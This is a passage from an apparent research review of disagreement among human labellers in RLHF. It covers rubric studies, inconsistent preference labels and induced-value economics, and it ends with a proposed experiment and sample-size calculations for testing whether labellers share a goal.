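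The assigned objective also changed during the project. Labellers had to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The final instructions made an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes. Labellers had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly", so they set part of the trade-off themselves. Even so, all 19 who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

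In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used 21 labellers' comparisons of summaries to look for groups with different rewards. They learned a short list of numbers to describe each person's preferences, split the labellers into two groups using these lists, and trained a reward model for each group. These models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of labels correctly, compared with 52.1 per cent for a single model for everyone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so none of the models had learned much. The pairs of labellers that looked most alike also changed when the lists grew from 8 numbers to 16. These results are too weak to show whether the groups wanted different things.

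### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

If people disagree because their instructions are vague, experts with a detailed rubric should agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Four language models each answered 90 messages written as if by people with mental-health problems. After practising with the rubric and discussing their differences for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

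The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers, and values below 0.40 count as poor under the guidelines they followed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows four of the eight factors.

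| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

These four correlations include the lowest and the highest, so agreement was poor on every factor. The psychiatrists agreed less about answers that might support suicidal thoughts, where their scores typically lay 0.60 points from their average, than about answers that might punish behaviour related to ADHD, where the typical distance was 0.46 points.

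Both measures count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one rater always scores two points below another, they rank all the answers identically, but alpha can still be negative. This seems to explain much of the result for boundaries, where one psychiatrist (rater A) averaged 3.82 and another (rater C) averaged 2.13. The intraclass correlation for this factor was slightly above zero, which requires the raters' scores to rise and fall together on average, so they were not generally reversing one another's rankings. A pairwise label doesn't depend on strictness, so the psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had compared answers instead of scoring them.

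Strictness can't explain all the differences, however. Rater C gave the lowest scores for empathy, boundaries and practical advice but the highest for the two harm factors, at 4.73 and 4.78. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so rater C apparently found the answers safe but inadequate. Jafari and colleagues instead read these scores as a sign that rater C saw more potential for harm.

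In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would stop a person from seeking help, and rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different but coherent clinical philosophies and doubt that more discussion would resolve the disagreement.

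Some of the disagreement may have arisen simply because the two psychiatrists attached different meanings to a factor, rather than valuing the same thing differently. When scoring boundaries, rater C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI. Rater A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Under the rubric, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and refers the user to professional care. An answer with a referral but no disclaimer partly fits both descriptions.

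The raters may also have imagined different patients. Rater B pointed out that the same answer could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to picture who would receive it. So two psychiatrists with the same goals could score an answer differently because they held different beliefs about the user.

After the scoring, interviewers asked people to explain their differences, so the philosophies may partly be after-the-fact explanations. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

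### How much instructions can settle

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses "discretion" to mean labellers' freedom to decide which answer is better. In its example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A labeller may want the answer to be accurate, refer the user to an expert and reduce the user's anxiety. How the labeller ranks these principles determines which answer they prefer.

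Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons into three kinds by which answer each principle favours. In a consensus, all the relevant principles favour the same answer. In a conflict, at least two favour different answers, and in a case of indifference, no principle is decisive. If the principles are features with positive reward weights, everyone should choose the same answer in a consensus, however different their weights are. Only conflicts therefore reveal how people weigh the principles against each other.

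In two public datasets of safety labels, Buyl and colleagues found that labellers had a great deal of discretion and frequently went against the answer that every relevant principle favoured. They call these choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles. The labellers may instead have cared about something that was not on the list of principles. Labellers usually receive only limited instructions, so departing from a list that researchers apply afterwards is not necessarily a mistake.

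Better instructions may reduce disagreement considerably. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) asked experts to judge answers to questions about images. In early trials, some experts marked answers down over points that the image could not settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told people to look for omissions as well as errors, count only major ones, and focus on what was objectively wrong.

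Three experts judged whether each answer was correct, and the share of answers on which all three agreed rose from 61 to 75 per cent. Three people guessing yes or no at random would all agree 25 per cent of the time. When the three experts were not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agreed, so the average agreement between two experts rose from 74 to 83 per cent. For judgments of which answer was better, the rate of what the researchers call "non-disagreement" rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

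The improvement came over several trials, and Yasunaga and colleagues describe no comparison group that kept the old instructions, so practice or a change in the questions or experts could explain part of it. The new instructions also narrowed the question. They helped people apply the same standard of correctness, but people who agree about major errors may still disagree about how to trade accuracy against brevity.

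### One standard or personal opinions

Whether disagreement between labellers is a problem depends on what their instructions were meant to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one standard, from descriptive labelling, which asks for each person's own view. In its experiment, groups labelled hate speech under different instructions, and people given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than people who gave their own opinions.

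Prescriptive labels, unlike descriptive ones, can test whether people who receive the same goal pursue it. Instructions for descriptive labels assign no common goal beyond giving an honest opinion, so two people whose labels imply different weights may both have followed the instructions. Projects often mix the two kinds. For example, the InstructGPT instructions set out a standard but also told labellers to use their best judgement for difficult trade-offs.

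*Hidden Consensus* used descriptive labelling. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to questions about local life, many of which touched on culture, religion or language. Three participants saw each question and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 questions (79 per cent), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A system that learned only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable answers.

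This finding doesn't show that people had different weights. Participants accepted 65 per cent of answers overall. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. A single person with fixed weights can also find several answers acceptable. If labellers must pick one of two acceptable answers, their choice may depend on a very small difference in reward, so they may often pick different answers without disagreeing about anything important.

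### Labels that may reflect no stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labellers often have no preference to express, although every explanation so far has assumed they do. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion (a non-attitude), or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind (a constructed preference).

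One analysis used scores that the same person gave to very similar material. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of opinions about language models' answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI is, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

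The second figure overstates the problem. For 392 of the 673 pairs of scores, the researchers expected one request to seem more harmful than the other, so a large difference could be reasonable. For the other 281, they considered the two requests equivalent. The scores differed by no more than 15 points in 71 per cent of these pairs, by 16 to 30 points in 12 per cent, and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These 281 pairs of scores cover only three pairs of requests.

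The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, in which a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same message. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions can't be generalised to all labels, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also judged from the content whether a stable preference was plausible.

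A person may score the same answer differently without having changed their preferences. People in PRISM score several models' answers side by side, so a greeting may get a lower score when it appears next to a better one. If a person lowers all the scores on the screen by 20 points, their preferences between the answers stay the same.

Inconsistency matters more if it pushes results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every request above 90 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale.

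Existing choice models already allow for unstable answers, which is the best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who has no preference between two greetings will choose each one half the time. With enough labels, the analyst correctly learns that the difference doesn't matter to that person. An analyst can also estimate consistency separately for each labeller, or let it vary between questions.

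This reply works for random answers but not for the effects of wording. If many people react to a phrase in the same way, the model will treat the phrase as something they value, and more labels will only make it more certain. Two people who share that reaction would also appear to share a goal. Ghafouri and colleagues argue for handling these problems differently, for example by excluding answers that carry no information and improving questions whose wording changes the answer. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way produces better reward models.

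Instability also can't explain all the disagreement between people. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 mental-health answers a 2 for boundaries, which someone without a settled view would be unlikely to do. Jafari and colleagues also report that rater C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the answers that rater A gave a 4. This adds little, since rater C gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all the answers, but such a steady gap between two people can't be random error.

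The two studies are compatible because Ghafouri and colleagues compared people with themselves, while Jafari and colleagues compared people with one another. Working out how much of the disagreement comes from variation within each person and how much from differences between people would require both comparisons for the same people and the same material.

### When the AI is part of the task

Records of people working with an AI system show what they ask for, accept and correct. These records are closer to demonstrations than to labels, because what a person does now can affect what the system does later. The AI is part of each person's environment, so if it adapts to its users, each of them faces a different task.

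Suppose two people with the same reward use a writing assistant that makes mistakes. Correcting a mistake costs 1.5 in effort and improves the text by 1. If the assistant remembers the correction, the user also avoids the same mistake next time, which is worth 2 and which the user discounts by 0.9. With β = 1, the log-odds of making a correction are

1 − 1.5 + 0.9 × 2m

where m is the probability that the assistant remembers. If it always remembers for the first user and never does for the second, the first corrects 79 per cent of mistakes and the second 38 per cent. An analyst who ignores the assistant's memory would conclude that a correction is worth 1.3 to the first user and −0.5 to the second, and that only the first cares enough about good writing to make the effort.

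The difference could begin by chance. If the assistant starts to remember corrections only for users who make several in their first week, a user who happens to make a few more early on will face a different task from then on. Known differences in the environment can help identify a reward, as they did when desk requests sometimes failed. But to know the differences here, the analyst needs a record of how the assistant behaved towards each user, not just the average user's experience.

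A partner's behaviour can also change how people act even when the rules stay the same. In Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game, players who received help from the other cook later shared more. An AI that helps some users more than others could likewise lead people who started out alike to act differently.

Labels have a milder version of this problem. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on answers from models they had already trained on earlier labels, so what people judged depended partly on previous labellers' choices. The measured disagreement can also depend on which model wrote the answers. The three psychiatrists used the same rubric for each model, but their scores for boundaries typically lay 0.92 points from their average for GPT-5's answers, compared with 0.76 points for the model with the next most disagreement.

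People may also behave differently because they know a system is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some participants were told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. They rejected more unfair offers than people who had not been told this, and so gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not benefit from the training.

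An analyst who ignores the training would overestimate how much these people dislike unfairness. Suppose the money in an offer is worth 2 to a person and its unfairness lowers that value by 1, so that the log-odds of accepting are 1 and they accept 73 per cent of the time. If rejecting the offer also teaches the AI to be fairer, and that is worth 1.5 to them, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and they accept 38 per cent of the time. The analyst would infer that unfairness lowers the offer's value by 2.5 instead of 1, although the person's dislike of unfair offers has not changed.

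Most paid labellers know that their labels will train a system, and some ordinary users know that their data might. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could use their data to train further models. A developer may want people to behave like teachers, because their choices then show what they want the system to do. But a reward inferred from those choices may not predict what the same people do when no system is learning from them.

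The effect can persist after the training ends. Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to reject more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers interpret this as a habit. Two people with the same instructions and payoffs may therefore behave differently because one of them used to train an AI.

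## How to run the test with human labellers

Existing labels rarely show whether people share a goal, because nobody knows what each labeller was trying to achieve. An experimenter can instead give people a goal with known weights, infer the weights from their choices, and compare the inferred weights with the assigned ones. They can also change the goal, the wording of the question or the difficulty of the task while keeping everything else the same. Three experiments have done parts of this.

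### Changing the goal by instruction

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked 25 people to walk across a virtual room with a path, targets and obstacles. Each person crossed the room four times under each of four instructions: follow the path, follow it and avoid the obstacles, follow it and collect the targets, or do all three. Walking into an obstacle set off a buzzer and reaching a target set off a fanfare, but only when the instructions mentioned those objects. Nobody earned money for following the instructions.

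The researchers assumed that each object attracts or repels a walker by rγ^d, where r is the weight on that kind of object, d is its distance and γ is a discount factor. They added up these effects across all the objects, applied the exponential choice rule, and estimated a weight and a discount factor for each person, instruction and kind of object. They then rescaled each person's three weights to add up to 1, ignoring the minus sign on obstacles, so the results describe how people traded off the kinds of object against each other, not how strongly they cared about them.

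On average, the inferred weights followed the instructions. The weights people gave to targets and obstacles when only one mattered also predicted the weights they gave when both did. The predicted weights for targets, obstacles and the path were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.41, and the actual weights were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40.

However, obstacles kept some weight even when the instructions didn't mention them, and people left the path to walk around them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from avoiding real obstacles. An assigned objective may therefore add to what people already want instead of replacing it. The weights on irrelevant objects also changed from one instruction to another.

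Although the averages are stable, people differ. When the instructions mentioned all three kinds of object, the standard error of the average obstacle weight was 0.029. With 25 people, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.15, so weights of 0.28 and 0.57 would both have been common. Some of this spread is estimation error. The researchers also report that people given the same instruction differed in a statistical test. But they made four estimates per person, each from a different set of three of the four crossings, so any two estimates share two crossings. If the test treated the estimates as independent, it overstated the evidence for differences between people.

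Predictions of where people walked are even less informative about individual weights. A simpler model gave equal weight to everything the instructions mentioned, gave no weight to anything else, and estimated only the discount factors. When people had to avoid obstacles but not collect targets, its predicted directions were off by an average of 27.7 degrees, compared with 27.4 for the model with personal weights. When they had to do both, the errors were 29.8 and 27.7 degrees. An analyst who looked only at prediction accuracy could easily conclude that everyone applied the instructions in the same way.

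### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the reward the same and tried to change how people turned it into labels. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game in which each move lost at least 1 point, collecting a coin earned 1, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. They then compared short clips of a vehicle's route. The researchers tried to get them to judge the clips by either partial return (the points scored within the clip) or regret (how far the clip fell short of the best possible play).

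They tried showing people the relevant number beside each clip, training people to calculate it, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgement by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judgement by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table shows whether the labels fitted the intended model better than a control group's labels did.

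| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | Better fit (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | Better fit (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, new game | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | No improvement |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly better fit (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Training labellers in regret did not carry over to a new game with a different scoring rule. The researchers suspect that tiredness was the cause, because these labellers found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a scale where 7 meant very difficult). Also, the control group in the new game already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

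Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including any good or bad luck. The labels did not shift significantly towards that way of judging, but did shift significantly towards regret.

These results show that two groups with the same scoring rules can produce different labels because of their training or the question they answer. The results are less reliable as estimates of the effect's size. Each person supplied up to 50 labels, but the significance tests compared individual labels, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers also dropped people who did badly on a comprehension survey or chose a clip that ended in disaster. In the same-game training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from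 the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to the training.

Labels that fit the intended model also didn't always lead to a better inferred reward. When labellers were trained in partial return on the same game they labelled, their labels fitted that model well, but the rewards inferred from them produced good play less often than rewards inferred from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial-return labels.

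### Measuring consistency with a known reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses known rewards to estimate consistency, β. Seven people saw five reward functions, one at a time. Each function gave points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. For each one, people gave five demonstrations and compared five pairs of routes. They had unlimited time to compare routes and could see how long each route spent on each colour, so comparing was easy. Demonstrating was hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key.

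For each of the five reward functions, the researchers estimated β from the other four, used that estimate to infer the reward from the person's behaviour, and measured the regret of a policy trained on the inferred reward. They compared this regret with the regret from assuming that β was 1. Estimating β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The gain was clearest when an algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001), because it could then rely on comparisons from people who demonstrated badly.

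This is another reason to estimate β separately for each kind of task. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because an analyst who overestimates it treats mistakes as deliberate choices. In their simulations, the fitted β was similar across reward functions for short-sighted demonstrators but varied much more for overoptimistic or pessimistic ones.

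The method assumes that the person wants the reward shown on the screen. The researchers acknowledge this assumption, which they describe as being able to "incept" a reward into someone's head. Someone who ignored the points would get a low β, as would someone who tried hard but made mistakes. Participants earned $20 an hour regardless of how they played, so they had no financial reason to pursue the points.

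### Paying people to want something

Economists usually pay people according to their choices, which they call inducing a value. For example, if people can redeem an otherwise worthless token for $3, they have a reason to value it at $3 whatever they think of tokens. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories of the wider economy.

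*Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) discusses when this works and when it fails. Smith later gave the conditions the names economists now use.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail with labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | Other things equal, people always prefer more money | A labeller stops trying after earning enough for the day |
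| Saliency | Pay depends on people's choices in a way they understand | A labeller earns a flat hourly rate or misreads the points rule |
| Dominance | Pay outweighs effort, boredom and personal taste | Reading carefully takes more time than the bonus is worth |
| Privacy | People know only their own payoffs | Labellers compare their bonuses in a shared chat room |
| Parallelism | People behave the same way outside the laboratory under similar conditions | Labellers follow a points rule but interpret ordinary guidelines in their own ways |

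Dominance is often the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a labeller values their time at $15 an hour, and that reading two answers carefully takes an extra minute but raises their chance of picking the right one from 0.6 to 0.9. The minute is worth 25 cents, so the bonus for a right answer must be at least 83 cents (25/0.3) to make careful reading worthwhile. With a smaller bonus, the labeller might skim and pick the shorter answer, and an analyst would conclude that they value brevity.

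Smith points out that the experimenter knows how much a person is paid but not how burdensome the person finds the effort, so the person's net reward is never known exactly. In his market experiments, he paid traders 5 cents per trade on top of their profit to offset the trouble of trading. He accepts that points without money can also work if people enjoy scoring more, but warns that the results then depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

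### A proposed experiment

The following design is a new proposal, not a published protocol. It tests whether people assigned the same objective make the same trade-off between correct facts and brevity, and whether each person makes the same trade-off in a second task.

Forty-eight people compare answers in two tasks. In one, the answers are for reading on a screen, and in the other, they are scripts for a phone assistant to read aloud. Everyone does both tasks under three conditions.

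| Condition | Instruction | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Paid points rule | Each correct fact earns 200 points and each word costs 1 point | Hourly rate plus a bonus for picking the answer with more points |
| Written guidelines | Prefer accurate answers and avoid unnecessary length, but put accuracy first | Hourly rate |
| Own judgement | Pick the answer you would rather receive | Hourly rate |

The points rule sets exactly how many words a fact is worth, which the guidelines leave unspecified, as real guidelines often do. Labellers in the own-judgement condition get no common objective, so that condition shows how much people differ without one. The hourly rate should be higher in the two conditions without a bonus, so that average earnings are the same in all three.

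In the main pairs, the longer answer contains one more correct fact and between 0 and 400 more words, with every difference equally likely. A wide spread of length differences is important because careful labellers may rarely make mistakes. If the only differences were 50, 150 and 250 words, a labeller who would accept up to 160 extra words for one more fact and another who would accept up to 240 would give identical labels if neither made mistakes.

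The screen marks the correct facts and shows each answer's word count. This makes the task less like ordinary labelling, but it prevents differences in knowledge from looking like differences in goals. It also lowers the bonus needed to satisfy dominance. If working out the points takes 10 extra seconds, worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour, and raises the chance of a right choice from 0.5 to 0.95, a bonus of about 9 cents is enough. Even close pairs, whose answers differ by only 50 points, need a bonus this large, because they are the most informative about the trade-off.

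Nothing happens after either answer, so reward shaping and foresight shouldn't affect the labels, and labellers should give the same answers whether they judge by partial return or by regret. The researchers should also tell all labellers the same thing about whether their labels will train an AI system, since people who think they are teaching a system may choose differently.

Each person does six blocks, one for each combination of task and condition. A block has 240 different pairs. Everyone judges the same 40 of these, called anchor pairs, in all three conditions of a task, at least a week apart. The researchers draw the other 200 at random for each person from a large pool. The anchor pairs let the researchers compare people directly, and the random pairs make it less likely that the results depend on a few unusual answers. Random allocation also prevents careful people from getting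 systematically different pairs from careless ones.

Later in the block, 24 of the pairs appear again with the two answers swapped. The analyst uses these repeats only to estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy and leaves them out of the tests that compare people.

Another 12 pairs test whether people are paying attention. In each, one answer has more correct facts and is also shorter. Before each block, people answer questions about the instructions, and in the paid condition they calculate the points for several example answers. They can try again after an explanation.

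The main analysis should include everyone who understood the instructions, even if some of their labels look wrong. Someone who labels each obvious pair correctly 95 per cent of the time still has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one of 12 wrong. Strict exclusions could also remove the people whose goals differ most, which would make labellers look more alike than they are. A second analysis should test whether dropping inattentive people changes the result.

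The three conditions can come in six orders and the two tasks in two, which makes 12 sequences, and the researchers randomly assign four people to each. Balancing the order matters because people who have just followed a points rule may keep using it when asked for their own opinion. The analyst can check for this by comparing only the first condition each person did, which gives 16 people per condition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, everyone received the four instructions in the same order.

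### Groups with known differences and known agreement

To check that the test can detect a difference, the researchers add 24 people who do only the paid condition, under a rule that gives 100 points for a fact instead of 200. Nobody tells participants how their rule compares with anyone else's, although the consent form says that rules may vary. The analysts don't know who received which rule until they have recorded their results.

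The analysts should find that the groups differ. They can also add these 24 people to the main group one at a time, compare each with everyone else, and count how many the test identifies as different. If it misses many of them in the paid condition, finding no differences under the guidelines is only weak evidence that people share a goal. A gap of 100 words is fairly easy to detect, so a harder version would add a group whose rule gives about 140 points per fact, which is close to the smallest difference that matters.

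The 48 people in the main experiment are split at random into two groups of 24 with the same rules, instructions and pay. The groups should go through separate copies of the study, so that comparing them can also reveal an accidental difference in procedure. Any other significant difference between them is a false alarm.

To measure how often the test gives false alarms, the analysts can repeat it 1,000 times, each time dividing the 48 people at random into two new groups. About 5 per cent of the results should be significant at the 5 per cent level. A much higher rate would probably mean that the test treats labels from the same person as independent. If each person supplies 240 labels with a correlation of 0.05 between them, a simple comparison of the groups' choice rates that ignores the correlation gives a false alarm about 59 per cent of the time.

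Researchers have to measure false alarms between groups, not individuals. Two people with the same points rule may really make different trade-offs, for instance if one also cares about answer quality and not just the bonus. Random assignment averages out such differences between groups, but not between two particular people.

### How many labels each person needs

Labellers 1 and 3 from the first section provide a simple example. When an extra fact adds 150 words, labeller 1 picks the longer answer with probability 0.62 and labeller 3 with probability 0.38. To distinguish two choice rates p₁ and p₂, each person has to supply about

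n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent labels. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 per cent power. With the unrounded rates of 0.6225 and 0.3775, n is about 62 labels per person.

This is a minimum, because two choice rates may differ only because of a difference in consistency. The table shows how many labels would be needed from labellers 1 and 3 for stronger conclusions, and how many from two people like labeller 1 to show that they agree.

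| What the labels have to show | Labels per person |
|---|---|
| Two people choose at different rates | 62 |
| They make different trade-offs, allowing for consistency | 75 to 93 |
| They prefer opposite answers, each significantly | 168 |
| Two people agree to within 63 words per fact | 225 |
| The same, if both are twice as consistent | 89 |

The second row is for the first step of the two-step likelihood-ratio test, with the labels split equally between extra lengths of 50, 150 and 250 words. Its range comes from two standard approximations. The one based on the standard errors of the estimated trade-offs gives 93, and the one based on the expected drop in log-likelihood gives about 75. The third row uses only 150-word pairs and gives an 80 per cent chance that both people's preferences are significant.

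The last two rows assume that the two people agree exactly. They use lengths spread evenly from 0 to 400 words and the equivalence margin from the earlier example, in which a loss of 5 words per pair was acceptable. Showing that two people agree takes more than three times as many labels as telling 0.62 from 0.38, which is the main reason each block has 240 pairs. For someone as consistent as labeller 1, 240 pairs give a standard error of about 15 words on the value of a fact.

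The number of labels needed also depends a lot on how consistent the labellers are, which the researchers won't know in advance. If labellers 1 and 3 were both half as consistent, their choice rates would be 0.56 and 0.44, and telling them apart would take about 250 labels each instead of 62. No simple formula accounts for this together with differences in consistency between people, correlated labels, exclusions and repeated tests on 48 people.

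A full study should therefore set its size by simulation. The researchers first run a small pilot to estimate how consistent people are and how much their answers vary between pairs with the same features. They then simulate labellers with similar consistency, generate their labels for the planned pairs, and run the entire analysis, including the exclusions and corrections for repeated tests. They repeat this thousands of times each for labellers who share a goal, labellers who differ slightly, and labellers who differ by an amount that matters, and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion in each case. If the analysis is wrong too often, they can add labels per person or add people, depending on which conclusion fails.

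Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used earlier data to choose the size of their training and question experiments. They split the labels from the experiment that showed people the relevant number into smaller and smaller sets, and looked for the smallest size at which the target model always made the influenced labels at least 100 times more probable than the control labels. They therefore used 500 pairs per group. This is better than guessing, but training people may have a weaker effect than showing them the number.

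If each label takes a minute, each block of the proposed experiment would take about four and a half hours. With the extra group, the whole study would need about 93,000 labels and 1,550 hours of work, which would cost roughly $23,000 at $15 an hour before bonuses. The researchers should spread the blocks over several weeks and include breaks, since tired people may become less consistent or start taking shortcuts.

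### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their tests, their equivalence margin and their rules for excluding people. They should also publish three conditions that must hold before they interpret the main results. The test must detect the group given the 100-point rule, it must give false alarms at about the expected rate when the main group is divided at random, and people given the 200-point rule must on average value a fact at close to 200 words. If any condition fails, the study neither supports nor refutes the assumption that people share a goal.

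If all three hold, the main evidence is how much people differ under each condition. The table gives some possible results. Each number is the standard deviation, across people, of how many words they think a fact is worth, after the analyst has removed sampling error.

| Paid points rule | Written guidelines | Own judgement | Effect on the shared-goal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 80 | Supports it, and suggests that the guidelines brought people together |
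| 10 | 15 | 15 | Supports it, but people may have agreed without the guidelines |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | Weakens it for guidelines like these |
| 60 | 70 | 80 | Leaves it open |

If people's trade-offs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 words, almost any two people would be within the 63-word margin of each other. If the standard deviation is 70 words instead, slightly more than half of pairs would be outside it. To support the assumption, equivalence tests would also have to show that nearly everyone is within the margin of the group as a whole. A small estimated spread isn't enough if the estimate is very uncertain.

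The paid condition makes it possible to interpret the other two. In the third row, the same people agree under the points rule but disagree under the guidelines, although the screen and the types of pair are the same. If they disagreed because some of them misread word counts or couldn't recognise facts, they would probably disagree under the points rule too. Most likely, they interpret the guidelines differently or want different things. Either would be a reason not to pool their labels, but clearer guidelines might fix the first. A follow-up could give half the people guidelines that state how many words a fact is worth.

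In the last row, people disagree even when the experimenter pays them to follow the same weights. The bonus may have been too small, or some people may have misunderstood the rule or used different shortcuts. The same problems could explain the disagreement under the guidelines, so we could learn little about people's goals from the study.

Agreement only in the paid condition would also be weak support. It would show that people can follow an explicit formula when they have a reason to, but most labellers work from guidelines that contain no formula.

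If everyone's trade-off changed in the same way between the two tasks, the researchers could pool people within each task but not apply the reward from one task to the other. If the average trade-off stayed at 200 words in both tasks while individuals moved up or down, the average reward would carry over but each person's own reward would not. Averages alone would hide these individual changes, so the researchers have to compare each person's change between tasks with the change expected from sampling error.
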